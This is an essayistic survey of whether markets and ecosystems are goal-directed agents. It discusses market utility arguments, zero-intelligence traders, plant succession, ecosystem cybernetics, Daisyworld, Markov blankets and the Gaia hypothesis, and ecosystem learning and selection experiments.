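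Nate Soares thinks total quantities are the wrong thing to rank. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023), he suggests that a market may instead have preferences over who gets what. This removes the contradiction in the two-buyer example. Ann does better when X is cheap and Bob does better when Y is cheap, so they disagree about which outcome is better rather than jointly preferring each outcome to the other.

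Wentworth's side of the dialogue replies that such a market still misses certain gains. Suppose an outsider offers two deals. In the first, Ann loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Ann gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Ann vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accepted both and Ann then gave Bob a pepper, each would have one more pepper than before. Soares expects sufficiently capable traders to notice this and find a way to do it.

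Wentworth came to accept much of this view. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, withdraws the earlier claim and argues that traders will sign contracts that fill the gaps in their joint ranking. The example is again pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom, John blocks a swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David blocks a swap to pepperoni. So if they can only get pepperoni by going through anchovy, they are stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

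They can do better by agreeing in advance that John will sometimes allow the first swap and David will sometimes allow the second. If they choose the two probabilities correctly, they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that traders can keep making such bargains until their joint preferences fit a single utility function. Some economists deny that markets have a utility function, and Wentworth and Lorell challenge them to explain why nobody has got rich by arranging the missing contracts.

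*Why Not Subagents?* describes its argument as a sketch. The argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers, that they don't disagree about how to share the gains, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment on the piece that the argument considers only one short-sighted rule, under which a group turns down any swap that a member dislikes at that moment. A group that looked further ahead might avoid the loss and still leave some options unranked.

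For real markets, the obvious answer to the challenge is that contracts cost money to write and enforce, and that traders keep their plans secret from one another. Soares himself grants that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding being pumped for money. Traders who bound themselves to act on one joint ranking would also have set up something like a firm or a cartel, which might well be an agent because it was an organised institution, not because it was a market.

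A market without a single utility function could still be an agent. Wentworth suggested that people may be more like committees than single maximisers, yet few would deny that people are agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit require an agent to have goals that it pursues robustly, which is a weaker requirement than a complete and consistent ranking of everything. A market might have such a goal, most plausibly finding prices at which supply meets demand.

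### How far the pattern depends on the traders

Pettit rejects this candidate, arguing that the pattern in which markets set prices is only as robust as the traders' desires. The pattern survives droughts, strikes and new inventions, but only because people still want to buy cheaply and sell dearly. If bond traders lost interest in profit and bought only the bonds of governments they admired, prices would reflect their admiration, and the market would have no way to correct this. In a firm, by contrast, if the sales staff stop trying, a manager whose job is to keep sales up can change their pay or replace them.

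A market does have some protection of this kind. If a few traders start buying bonds out of admiration, others can profit by selling to them, which pushes prices back. But this works only while the others want money. The objection that a swarm also depends on its bees is harder to answer. If every scout lost the urge to dance, the swarm would not find a home either.

A swarm and a market differ in why their parts behave as they do. Scouts dance at least partly because colonies whose scouts danced well found better homes and left more offspring, so the dances' benefit to the swarm helps explain why scouts dance. A bond trader who sells when the price is high helps balance supply and demand, but that is not why she sells. The balance is a by-product, meaning an effect of the parts' behaviour that does not help explain that behaviour.

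A famous experiment seems to show that the pattern does not depend on traders' desires. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced people with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer had a value for each unit, and each seller had a cost. Efficiency is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the maximum possible gain.

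In Gode and Sunder's auction experiments, one group of trading programs bid at random and captured on average about 78% of the possible gains from trade. A second group also bid at random but could not trade at a loss, so a buyer never bid more than a unit was worth to her and a seller never asked for less than it cost him. These programs captured nearly 99%, and human traders in the same markets captured about 98%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of such an auction comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motives or intelligence.

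A market with four traders shows how this can happen. One buyer values a unit at $10 and the other at $6. One seller has a cost of $2 and the other $11. The best outcome is a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $2 seller, for a gain of $8. If traders may make losses, all four may end up trading, and the total gain is only $3, which is the buyers' combined value of $16 minus the sellers' combined cost of $13. If traders may not make losses, the $11 seller can never sell, because neither buyer can bid that much. The $2 seller then trades with one of the two buyers, for a gain of $8 or $4.

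Now suppose that in each round the $2 seller asks a random price between $2 and $12, and one buyer, picked by a coin toss, bids a random amount up to her value. A buyer who values the unit at v then has a chance of

(v − 2)² / 20v

of making a trade when she is picked. This is 32% for the $10 buyer and about 13% for the $6 buyer. The better trade therefore comes first about 71% of the time, and the expected efficiency is about 85%, though nobody in this market is trying to achieve anything.

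In a review of such models, Ladley traces the idea to the economist Gary Becker, who studied consumers that choose at random within their budgets. Ladley writes that the market in Becker's model was in effect "creating system-level rationality". If that is right, Pettit seems to be wrong, because the pattern can persist even when the traders have no desires.

Later work shows that the result is narrower than it looks. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) found that random traders' average prices can be far from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are not symmetrical. In an extreme case, every seller has a cost of $50 and there are more sellers than buyers, so competition should bring the price down to $50. But random sellers ask for anything from $50 upwards, so the average price has to be higher. Efficiency can remain high, since it doesn't matter which of these sellers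 makes a sale, but the market has not reached the equilibrium price. Cliff and Bruten got much closer to human results by giving the programs a simple ability to learn.

A market's efficiency also depends on the details of the auction. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeats the 1993 simulations and finds that their high efficiency depends on a previously unnoticed rule. After each trade, the auction cancelled every standing bid and offer, so all the traders had to submit new ones. In *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency*, even simulated markets with smart traders became more efficient only when the rules restricted the traders' freedom. If efficiency were the market's own goal, we would expect it to hold up better when the rules or traders change.

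The ban on losses is the most important detail for Pettit's argument. Gode and Sunder treated it as a discipline that the market imposes, and in their simulations the software did impose it. Outside the laboratory, no auction house checks whether a painting is worth the bid to the bidder. She usually avoids paying more than it is worth to her because she does not want to lose money. The random programs had no desires, but the experimenters had built the effect of this desire into them. When they removed it, efficiency dropped by about twenty points.

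The traders' values also determine which outcome is efficient. In the four-trader market, the efficient outcome is for the $10 buyer to get the unit. If the other buyer's value rises from $6 to $15, the efficient outcome is for her to get it, and the auction will tend to give it to her instead. The auction tends to allocate the unit according to the buyers' values even if both buyers are mistaken about what they are buying.

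## Does an ecosystem regulate itself towards a goal?

After a fire clears a patch of forest, birches and other light-loving trees often come up first. Beeches grow slowly in their shade and eventually take over. If much the same mix of trees returns after a fire, a storm or a century of farming, the forest reaches one state from many starting points. It is then goal-directed in the weak sense that a thermostat is. Ecologists have disagreed for more than a hundred years about whether it is goal-directed in any stronger sense.

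### An organism or a set of neighbours

In *Plant Succession* (1916), the American botanist Frederic Clements described a region's vegetation as an organism that arises, grows, matures and dies. He called its adult form the "climax", the community that the local climate would support in the long run.

Henry Gleason replied, most famously in 1926, that a plant community is largely a coincidence. Seeds arrive by chance, and each species grows wherever it can tolerate the conditions, so two trees stand side by side because the place suits both. According to *The Evolution of Ecosystem Ecology*, Gleason suffered greatly for this view, though many people would now find it sensible. Arthur Tansley, who introduced the word "ecosystem", also rejected the idea of a superorganism, but he called vegetation a "quasi-organism".

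If a community were much like an organism, its species should come and go together. In the late 1940s Robert Whittaker surveyed plants on the slopes of the Great Smoky Mountains and found that each species became rarer at its own elevation, and that few species shared a boundary. Fossil pollen also shows that North American trees spread north after the last ice age at different speeds and by different routes, so some forests that look ancient are fairly recent mixtures.

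Gleason's view can still explain why forests recover. Suppose that when a birch dies, a beech replaces it 60% of the time, because beech seedlings tolerate shade. When a beech dies, a birch replaces it 10% of the time. A wood that starts with only birches will be 60% beech after one generation of trees, 78% after two and 83% after three. A wood that starts with only beeches will fall to 90% beech and then 87%. Both approach 86% because of what tends to grow under each kind of tree, although nothing in the wood represents that figure. Henry Horn modelled woods in New Jersey in roughly this way in the 1970s.

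Some ecosystems have more than one state they return to. A shallow lake can stay clear for years because plants on the bottom hold down the mud and compete with algae. If enough fertiliser washes in, algae can cloud the water and shade out the plants, and the lake may stay murky even after the fertiliser stops. The lake's behaviour gives no reason to treat one state as its goal and the other as a failure, though anglers may prefer the clear one.

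### Is anything in control?

After the Second World War, ecologists began to describe this kind of stability in terms of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. According to the ecologist O'Neill, systems analysis represented complex systems as parts joined by feedback loops that kept the whole near a constant equilibrium. This fitted the older idea of a balance of nature.

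In 1979 two physiologists, Engelberg and Boyarsky, denied that ecosystems were cybernetic. Alcíbar (2003) summarises their case in *La metáfora cibernética y los ecosistemas*. They held that a cybernetic system has an information network that connects its parts and regulates the whole, and that causes with little energy produce effects with a lot. For example, a tiny current in a thermostat switches on a furnace, and a trace of hormone from a gland changes how fast the whole body burns fuel. Engelberg and Boyarsky thought that ecosystems mostly just pass matter and energy around. They accepted that a predator and its prey could form a cybernetic pair, but denied that such pairs joined all the parts of an ecosystem into one network.

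Several ecologists replied in 1981, including Bernard Patten and Eugene Odum, who argued that ecosystems have two networks. One carries matter and energy, as when a rabbit eats grass. The other consists of signals, such as scents and plant chemicals, and controls the first.

McNaughton and Coughenour gave the example of the western pine beetle. Vapours from a ponderosa pine's resin attract female beetles. As the females feed, they turn chemicals in the bark into a scent that attracts males while beetles are few and repels them once the tree is crowded. The amount of scent is minute compared with the amount of wood affected, so this is a clear case of amplification.

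The beetles show that Engelberg and Boyarsky were wrong to find no amplification in ecosystems, but they do not show that the forest as a whole is under control. The links in a food web can be cybernetic without the whole web being cybernetic, although Alcíbar argues otherwise. Similarly, every house in a street can have a thermostat without the street having one. The street's average temperature then depends on the temperature each household prefers.

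*The Holistic Features of Ecosystem Cybernetics* (Zhao, 2025) describes the position Odum and Gary Barrett later set out in the fifth edition of the textbook. In their view, control in an ecosystem is internal and spread across many subsystems, with no set point or centre, and the whole does not tend towards any particular state. In a meadow, for instance, tiny parasites kill some of the insects that eat grass, so more grass survives and the meadow as a whole photosynthesises more. Odum first called the resulting stability "homeostasis", the word for the body's ability to keep its temperature or blood sugar steady, but later preferred "homeorhesis", which means keeping to a course of change.

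Odum's account, in which ecosystems have feedback but no set point, answers critics who ask where an ecosystem's controller is. But the set point was the part of the comparison with a thermostat that mattered most for goals. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 15, the difference is an error that the heating should correct. An ecosystem with no set point has no such errors. If a burnt forest turns into grassland instead of growing back, the feedback between grass, insects and parasites carries on as before, and Odum's account gives no reason to call the grassland an error.

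In the preprint *The Reality of Constraint and the Illusion of Control in Ecological Networks* (2025), the ecologist Patricia Lane argues that ecosystems have constraint, meaning limits on how their parts can change, rather than control. Lane reserves "control" for cases where feedback guides a system towards its purpose, and asks anyone who uses the word to specify what controls what, how, and with what result. If every causal influence counted as control, every species in a food web would be controlling others and under their control at the same time.

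One preprint represents a food web as a network of plus and minus signs. More prey leads to more predators (plus), and more predators lead to fewer prey (minus). Multiplying the signs around the loop gives a minus, so an increase in prey eventually leads to a decrease. A web is more likely to be stable if such negative loops outweigh the positive ones, and short loops stabilize it more than long ones. The preprint compares a plankton food web of 21 nodes and 69 links with 500 random webs of the same size. The real web differed clearly from the random ones in how many of its nodes limited their own growth and in several small patterns of links.

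Food webs have a structure that chance would rarely produce. But a structure can limit what happens without having a goal, as a river's banks limit where water flows. On this view, Patten and Odum had good evidence of constraint but described it as control. The preprint also describes the food web as an "anticipatory, self-regulating system", which is more than a diagram of plus and minus signs can show.

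### Quantities that rise as a forest grows

Some ecologists have tried to identify an ecosystem's goal by finding a quantity that it maximises. Howard Odum proposed power, the rate at which the system captures and uses energy. Sven Jørgensen proposed stored energy that can do work, which he estimated by weighting each species' biomass by the complexity of its genes. *Systems Ecology, Energy Networks, and a Path to Sustainability* (Fath, 2017) lists others, including how much energy the system dissipates, how long energy stays in it, and how much it recycles. Ecologists call these quantities "goal functions" when they build them into models.

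Some of the proposals seem to conflict, but Fath shows that they can both be true. According to one, a maturing ecosystem dissipates more energy, and according to another, it dissipates less per tonne of living matter. Suppose that a forest grows from 100 tonnes to 400 while the energy it dissipates each day doubles from 20 units to 40. The amount per tonne has halved even though the total has doubled. Fath and colleagues compared ten of these proposals in 2001 and concluded that they were compatible, since ecosystems capture more energy as they develop, keep it longer and recycle more of it.

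When ten quantities rise together in a forest, the trend is useful for ecology but gives no reason to choose one of them as the forest's goal. A cheetah chasing a gazelle also increases several quantities at once, including its heart rate, its body temperature and the distance it has run. We identify catching the gazelle as the goal because the cheetah still does it when the other quantities would stop rising. If the gazelle stumbles, the cheetah catches it instead of running on to keep its heart rate up. To show that power was a forest's goal, an ecologist would need a similar case, in which stored energy or recycling fell and the forest changed in some other way that kept its power high.

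Fath asks whether a goal function drives change in an ecosystem or merely tracks it. In a young forest, energy capture rises because seedlings that reach unused light grow, leaving less light unused. The total energy captured results from the growth of individual plants and plays no part in explaining why they grow.

Competition between plants can also make the system as a whole do worse. In a mixed field of wheat, tall plants shade short ones and so tend to leave more seed. But from the 1960s, farmers who sowed only short varieties often got more grain, partly because these plants put less of their growth into stalks. Competition in the mixed field was therefore not maximising grain. Stalks store energy too, though, so whether competition seems to maximise something depends on which quantity an observer measures.

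Bergandi (2000), in *Eco-cybernetics*, argues that the Odum brothers' models translate every property of an ecosystem into energy and so miss whatever is distinctive about the whole. Because the models record only energy, the only changes they can show are changes in energy.

People have made similar claims about the whole planet. In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life, much as a body regulates itself. *Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis* (Herrmann-Pillath, 2011) presents a later version by Axel Kleidon, in which the Earth system tends to turn concentrated energy into diffuse heat as fast as its structure allows, and moves ever further from equilibrium. So even people who agree that Gaia has a direction disagree about whether the planet holds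 conditions steady or keeps changing.

Maximum entropy is a statistical method that predicts the state of a complex system by picking the most probable state that fits what is known. Herrmann-Pillath also warns that the method's success does not by itself show that the Earth physically maximises entropy production. To show that, one has to find the mechanisms.

### A planet of black and white daisies

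Montgomery and Hipólito (2023), in *Resurrecting Gaia*, review the evidence for planetary regulation. The sun has become at least 30% brighter since life began, yet the Earth's temperature has stayed within the range that life can survive. Rivers keep carrying salt into the sea, but the sea has not become too salty for life. Lovelock thought that surviving this long by luck was as unlikely as driving blindfold through rush-hour traffic unharmed. One answer is that observers can exist only on planets where life has survived. Another is that some of the regulation may not need life. For example, when the climate warms, rain and rock react faster and remove more carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the climate.

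Critics such as Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins had a more basic objection. They could not see how organisms without foresight would come to regulate a planet, since the Earth does not compete with other planets under natural selection. In 1983 Andrew Watson and Lovelock answered with a model called Daisyworld.

Daisyworld is an imaginary planet where only white and black daisies grow. An albedo is the fraction of light that a surface reflects, and it is 0.75 for white daisies, 0.25 for black ones and 0.5 for bare ground. Let w and b be the fractions of the planet that white and black daisies cover, and x the fraction that is bare. The area of white daisies changes according to

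dw/dt = w(xg − 0.3)

where 0.3 is the death rate and g is the growth rate at the white daisies' own temperature. Black daisies follow the same equation with b in place of w and with g taken at their temperature. At a temperature of T degrees Celsius,

g = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

so both kinds grow best at 22.5 degrees and stop growing at 5 and at 40.

The planet's average temperature T comes from balancing the sunlight it absorbs against the heat it radiates:

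917L(1 − A) = σ(T + 273)⁴

Here L is the sun's brightness, A = 0.5x + 0.75w + 0.25b is the planet's average albedo, and σ is a physical constant, about 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. In the simpler of Watson and Lovelock's two versions, a patch with albedo a has the temperature

T + 20(A − a)

so ground under black daisies is always 10 degrees warmer than ground under white ones.

Suppose the sun starts out dim and slowly brightens. The equations then give these temperatures, once the daisies have had time to settle at each brightness:

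| Brightness of the sun (L) | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | White cover | Black cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −9 °C | −9 °C | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 11 °C | 25 °C | 12% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 27 °C | 22 °C | 40% | 27% |
| 1.2 | 41 °C | 20 °C | 58% | 10% |
| 1.4 | 53 °C | 21 °C | 69% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 64 °C | 64 °C | 0% | 0% |

Black daisies take hold when L reaches about 0.72, because they absorb enough light to warm themselves. As they spread they warm the planet too, and its temperature jumps from about 3 degrees to 24. As the sun brightens, white daisies gain ground because they keep cooler. Just above L = 1.56, even the white daisies die out, and the temperature jumps from about 31 degrees to 62.

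Oddly, while both kinds survive, a brighter sun makes the planet cooler. When neither population is growing or shrinking, xg must equal 0.3 for each. They share the same bare ground, so g must be the same for both. Their temperatures differ by 10 degrees, and the growth curve is symmetrical about 22.5, so the white daisies must be at 17.5 degrees and the black ones at 27.5, however bright the sun is. Putting 17.5 into the formula for a white patch gives

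T = 32.5 − 20A

for the planet as a whole. A brighter sun leads to more white daisies and so to a higher albedo, and the average temperature falls. A thermostat that cooled a room whenever the weather outside got hotter would seem faulty. Daisyworld does this because nothing in it is set to keep the average temperature constant.

In the model, 22.5 degrees is only the temperature at which a single daisy grows best. No part of the planet compares the average temperature with 22.5 degrees and responds to the difference.

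Daisyworld contains something like a representation of the sun. The balance between white and black daisies tracks the sun's brightness and also determines how much light the planet reflects. But no state in Daisyworld represents a target temperature. The balance of daisies is therefore a little like the tin price, which tracks scarcity and changes what people do although no one has set a target for it.

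The planet also does not recover from every disturbance. If a disease killed nearly all the daisies when the sun's brightness was 1.4, the few white survivors would be on ground at about 48 degrees, too hot for them to grow. They would die, and the planet would stay at 53 degrees, although the daisies had kept it at 21 under the same sun.

### What the daisies cannot do

Daisyworld shows that a planet can regulate its temperature without foresight and without competing against other planets. Montgomery and Hipólito report that later work explains this regulation entirely by competition between the daisies, at least on some timescales. Models that replace temperature with nutrient recycling behave in much the same way. But the result depends on what the daisies can do.

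In the original model, daisies always grow best at 22.5 degrees. In 1998 David Robertson and Joseph Robinson let each kind's preferred temperature evolve. As the sun brightened, the daisies adapted to the heat instead of changing the climate, and regulation broke down. Timothy Lenton and Lovelock replied in 2000 that real organisms can adapt only so far, since no plant can evolve to grow in boiling water. With limits on adaptation, the planet regulated its temperature again. Both sides seem right about their own models. The dispute also shows that the planet's "target" temperature depends on the limits of what daisies can tolerate and shifts if those limits do.

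The model also assumes that whatever helps a daisy locally also changes the planet's climate in a helpful direction. In a cold climate, dark petals warm both the daisy and the planet. If dark petals warmed the daisy but also released a gas that strongly cooled the planet, dark daisies would still do better than white ones in the cold, but the planet would get colder as they spread. Competition between the daisies would then drive the climate away from the temperature at which they grow best.

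Something like this may have happened on Earth. More than two billion years ago, microbes began releasing oxygen as a waste product of photosynthesis. The oxygen probably destroyed much of the methane that kept the planet warm, and some scientists think it helped cause an ice age. The microbes benefited from photosynthesis regardless of its effect on the climate. Daisyworld's daisies also affect the climate only as a side effect, but Watson and Lovelock gave them a useful one.

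### Does the biosphere have a Markov blanket?

A more ambitious argument that the biosphere is an agent is based on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain and later extended to living things. It starts from the idea of a boundary through which all influences must pass.

Imagine a woman in a sealed room with a telephone. If you know everything that has come down the line, knowing the weather outside tells you nothing more about what she will do, because news of the weather could only have reached her by telephone. Statisticians would say that her behaviour and the weather are conditionally independent, given the calls. In symbols, A and B are conditionally independent given C if

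p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates a system from everything else. Friston divides these variables into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. For a person whose only contact with the outside world is by phone, incoming calls are like sensory states and the calls she makes are like active states.

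According to the principle, a system that lasts must mostly stay in states that are usual for it. A fish that spends much time on dry land will not be a fish for long. The "surprise" of a state with probability p is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a state that the system is in half the time and 4.6 for one that it is in 1% of the time. Free energy, in this statistical sense, is

free energy = surprise + mismatch

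where the mismatch measures how far the system's implicit estimate of its surroundings differs from the best estimate it could make from its blanket. The mismatch is never negative, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. It can do this by changing its internal states to reduce the mismatch, which resembles perception, or by acting so that it meets fewer surprises.

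Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) say in *The Markov blankets of life* that one can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary "agent" that gathers evidence for its own existence. They acknowledge that this description is too broad. Two pendulums hanging from one beam affect each other only through the beam, so each has a blanket, but few people would call a pendulum an agent. They therefore distinguish "mere" active inference, which pendulums also perform, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system can adjust how it interacts with its surroundings. Barandiaran's definition of agency includes a similar condition.

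Montgomery and Hipólito apply the principle to Gaia. They argue that the biosphere meets the conditions for a description in terms of prediction and action, because it has lasted for billions of years far from equilibrium and a Markov blanket can separate it from the rest of the cosmos. On this description, the greenhouse effect, soil acidity and the number of living things all reflect the biosphere's attempts to predict solar and volcanic activity.

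This blanket is hard to locate exactly. Montgomery and Hipólito list the composition of the atmosphere among the sensory states, but treat the strength of the greenhouse effect, which depends on that composition, as active. They also count the Earth's magnetic field as active and the planet's molten core as external, although the core produces the field. They count the Earth's gravity as active too, although it would pull on the Moon in the same way if there had never been life on Earth. None of this looks like adaptive active inference, because the biosphere can't adjust gravity or the magnetic field to its own advantage.

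Montgomery and Hipólito also cite a more careful proposal by Sergio Rubin and colleagues about the climate. The internal states are the rates at which living things process energy, and the external states are changes in radiation from the sun. The sensory states are ocean-driven changes in global temperature, and the active states are changes in the greenhouse effect and in how much sunlight the Earth reflects. But sunlight also affects how fast leaves grow without first warming the ocean, so the proposed blanket doesn't fully separate the internal states from the external ones. Rubin and colleagues could reply that this direct effect is small enough to ignore over the periods they study. That may be a good reason to leave the effect out of a model, even though it exists.

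In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two things that are both called Markov blankets. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model that shows which variables researchers can ignore once they know certain others. It can change when researchers add a variable or measure more often. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that inferring a Friston blanket from a Pearl blanket requires further philosophical assumptions that the mathematics does not supply.

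In Daisyworld, once you know the temperature of each patch, knowing the sun's brightness doesn't help you predict how fast the daisies there will spread. The equations already predict everything the daisies do, so we gain little by calling the temperatures sensory states and the planet's albedo an active state, and saying that the daisies infer how bright the sun is. Similarly, saying that Dennett's lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do.

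Montgomery and Hipólito concede much of this. They call Markov blankets "epistemic (statistical) tools" and accept that the Earth is continuous with the rest of the universe. They also describe the Gaia hypothesis as a perspective that should be judged by its usefulness and can be unpragmatic but not false. If so, their argument can show that treating the biosphere as an agent is sometimes helpful, but not that the biosphere is one.

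Yet they diagnose a disorder in humanity, which knows that it is damaging the climate and does not stop. They see this as an imbalance in the Markov blanket, call it "biophilia deficiency syndrome", and compare it to Parkinson's disease. A doctor can diagnose Parkinson's because a patient's body can work well or badly, however anyone models it. If the blanket is only a tool, an imbalance in it may just mean that the model fits people poorly. There are good reasons to stop damaging the climate, but they come from the harm to people and other living things.

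## Can an ecosystem learn, or be selected as a whole?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. We would say it was working badly if it pumped too little blood, but not if it pumped well in silence. Pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, because ancestors whose hearts pumped better left more offspring, while the sound is a by-product. Apart from human design, purposes usually come from a history of selection for some effect, so to judge whether an ecosystem has a purpose, we need to know whether selection has ever acted on whole ecosystems.

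A by-product can be large and useful without being a goal. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) gives the example of an earthworm whose burrowing lets air into the soil, which leads to a greater variety of plants. To show that this variety was a goal of the meadow, a biologist would need evidence that varied meadows had outlasted or outbred others, and that meadows are varied today for that reason.

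Some accounts of agency, such as Daniel Dennett's, don't depend on a system's history. But a history of selection as a whole would answer the objection that whatever a forest seems to do for itself is a side effect of what its trees do for themselves. Honeybee colonies, which reproduce as wholes, have such a history.

Most ecosystems do not reproduce in this way. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these respects. A newly dug pond may get its algae from one older pond, its snails from another and its beetles from a third. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) uses a phrase from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to describe such a community, saying it has "too many parents". A pond with fifty parents need not resemble any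 of them more than it resembles other ponds, so it may not meet Lewontin's third condition.

### How a community could remember

Selection among individual organisms might still organise a community in ways that resemble learning. Power, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *What can ecosystems learn?*, based their argument for this on a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. When two neurons are active together, the connection between them gets stronger. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the activity of the two neurons, the connection changes by

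r xᵢxⱼ

where r is the rate of learning. A network that follows this rule can store several patterns and later complete one of them from a fragment.

In the ecological version, xᵢ is the population density of species i, and the connection is the effect that one species has on another's growth. Power and colleagues considered only species that compete. In their model, each individual of species i adds to the population at the rate

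(m/k)(k + ωᵢ₁x₁ + ωᵢ₂x₂ + …)

where m is the species' natural growth rate, k is the density it would reach without competitors, and each ω is a negative number that measures how much another species harms it. Suppose a mutant suffers less from species j, so that ωᵢⱼ rises by a small amount g. The mutant's growth rate then rises by (m/k)gxⱼ, which is large only if species j is common. Such mutants also appear more often if species i is common. Competition between the two species therefore eases at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, as in Hebb's rule.

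The model also needs a trade-off. A plant that stops competing with one neighbour for shallow water may have to compete with another for deep water, so Power and colleagues kept the total competition that each species faces constant. Suppose that plants A and B have density 3 in wet periods and 1 in dry ones, while C and D have the reverse. Over one wet and one dry period, the products of A's and B's densities add up to 9 + 1 = 10, while those for A and C add up to 3 + 3 = 6. Competition therefore eases most between A and B, and because the total is fixed, A ends up competing less with B and more with C and D. If this goes far enough, a head start for A in a plot will also help B and suppress C and D, whatever the weather.

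Power and colleagues simulated 400 species that all competed equally at first. One environment raised the carrying capacity of some species by 1% and lowered that of the rest by 1%, and a second environment did the same with a different set. The simulation switched between the two environments after every round of evolution. The researchers then removed both environmental effects and started the community from various mixtures of species.

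Power and colleagues found four kinds of recall. The community settled into one of the two patterns it had experienced when it started from random densities. It rebuilt a whole pattern from a few species typical of it. It repaired a pattern even when they had scrambled 80% of it. When they started it from a 55:45 blend of the two, it settled into whichever was closer instead of staying in between. However, they excluded starting mixtures that looked more like the reverse of a stored pattern, because the reverse is also stable in this kind of network.

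After evolving, the community also responded differently to environmental change. Before evolution, a gradual shift from the first environment to the second changed the species gradually. Afterwards, the community kept its old pattern until well past the halfway point and then switched abruptly. A shift towards an unfamiliar pattern still had a gradual effect.

### Frequent is not the same as good

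A stored pattern carries information about past conditions and guides which species grow, so it is a representation in a weak sense. But Hebb's rule strengthens whatever occurs often, whether or not it is beneficial. When Power and colleagues let the community evolve in one environment for 800 rounds, it kept returning to the pattern it had learnt there, even after they changed the environment to favour different species.

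In the prediction market, money moved towards traders who forecast well, much as Bayes' rule moves confidence towards hypotheses that predict well, so the price became more accurate. The ecological model gives an ecosystem a memory but no goal, because nothing in it favours stored patterns that make the community more productive, or even ones that keep the memory working. In longer simulations, one of the two patterns crowded out the other and then broke down itself, as species that had done well in both environments took over.

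Power and colleagues say that nobody has to describe the process as learning, since individual selection and population growth account for all of it. They raise the possibility that a community could use such a memory to solve problems, as some artificial networks do, but leave that question for future research.

So far, the recall has appeared only in simulations, where species compete symmetrically and there are no predators or mutually helpful partners. Birds can easily cross the narrow strait between Bali and Lombok, yet the islands have distinct sets of species, and some biologists conjecture that each set has evolved together into a network that resists newcomers. Power and colleagues also propose a laboratory test. Researchers would take a stable mixture of microbes, force it into a different mixture by changing the temperature for many generations, and then restore the old temperature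 to see whether the second mixture had become stable too. Replacing the original species with evolved ones, one at a time, would show whether the memory belonged to the community or to a single species.

Field researchers have looked for simpler traces of the past. *Plant selection and soil legacy enhance long-term biodiversity effects* (Zuppinger-Dingley, Flynn and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the benefits of plant diversity may grow over time because selection favours plants suited to diverse surroundings. But in a later experiment with four grasses, reported in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics modulate plant responses to global change depending on plant diversity*, the history of the plants and soil had little effect on plant growth. A community could carry such traces of past conditions without having two patterns that it can recall.

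### Breeding pots of soil

People can make ecosystems reproduce in the laboratory. In *Artificial ecosystem selection*, Swenson, Wilson and Elias (2000) grew thale cress, a small weed, in pots containing a sample of living soil, and weighed the plants. They started each new generation of one line with soil from the pots with the heaviest plants, and of a second line with soil from the pots with the lightest. They also bred small pond communities for high or low acidity. In both experiments the high and low lines diverged, although plant weight varied widely from one generation to the next. They concluded that part of the variation between ecosystems was heritable, even though each ecosystem started with thousands of species.

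Later results have been mixed. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) combined 13 experiments that compared selected communities with randomly chosen ones. It did not include the soil and pond experiments. The traits ranged from the breakdown of pollutants to the greenness of a host plant's leaves. On average, the selected communities did about 28% better than the controls, with a margin of error from 7% worse to 76% better. Much of that average came from one experiment, in which selected microbes became about nine times as good as the controls at breaking down an antifungal drug. Without it, the average gain was about 9% and not quite statistically significant.

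The response is weak partly because community traits are hard to pass on. A new community starts from a small sample of an old one, and samples differ by chance. According to *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, someone who tries to transfer 100 cells with a precise pipette may transfer anywhere from 70 to 130. The cells also go through several generations in each round of selection, and some kinds multiply faster than others, as *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* describes. By the time the experimenter measures the new community, its mix of species may have drifted far from its parent's.

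Outside conditions also add noise. In *Multi-Generation Ecosystem Selection of Rhizosphere Microbial Communities Associated with Plant Genotype*, researchers selected soil microbes for eight generations based on the weight of the thale cress plants grown with them. They saw some response, but plants in sterile soil without the selected microbes varied similarly from generation to generation.

Yu and colleagues also found that selection worked better when experimenters did not mix the chosen communities before starting new ones. Mixing gives each new community several parents, so this result supports Godfrey-Smith's warning. If natural ponds and forests exchange species as freely as these mixed communities did, they are poor candidates for selection as wholes.

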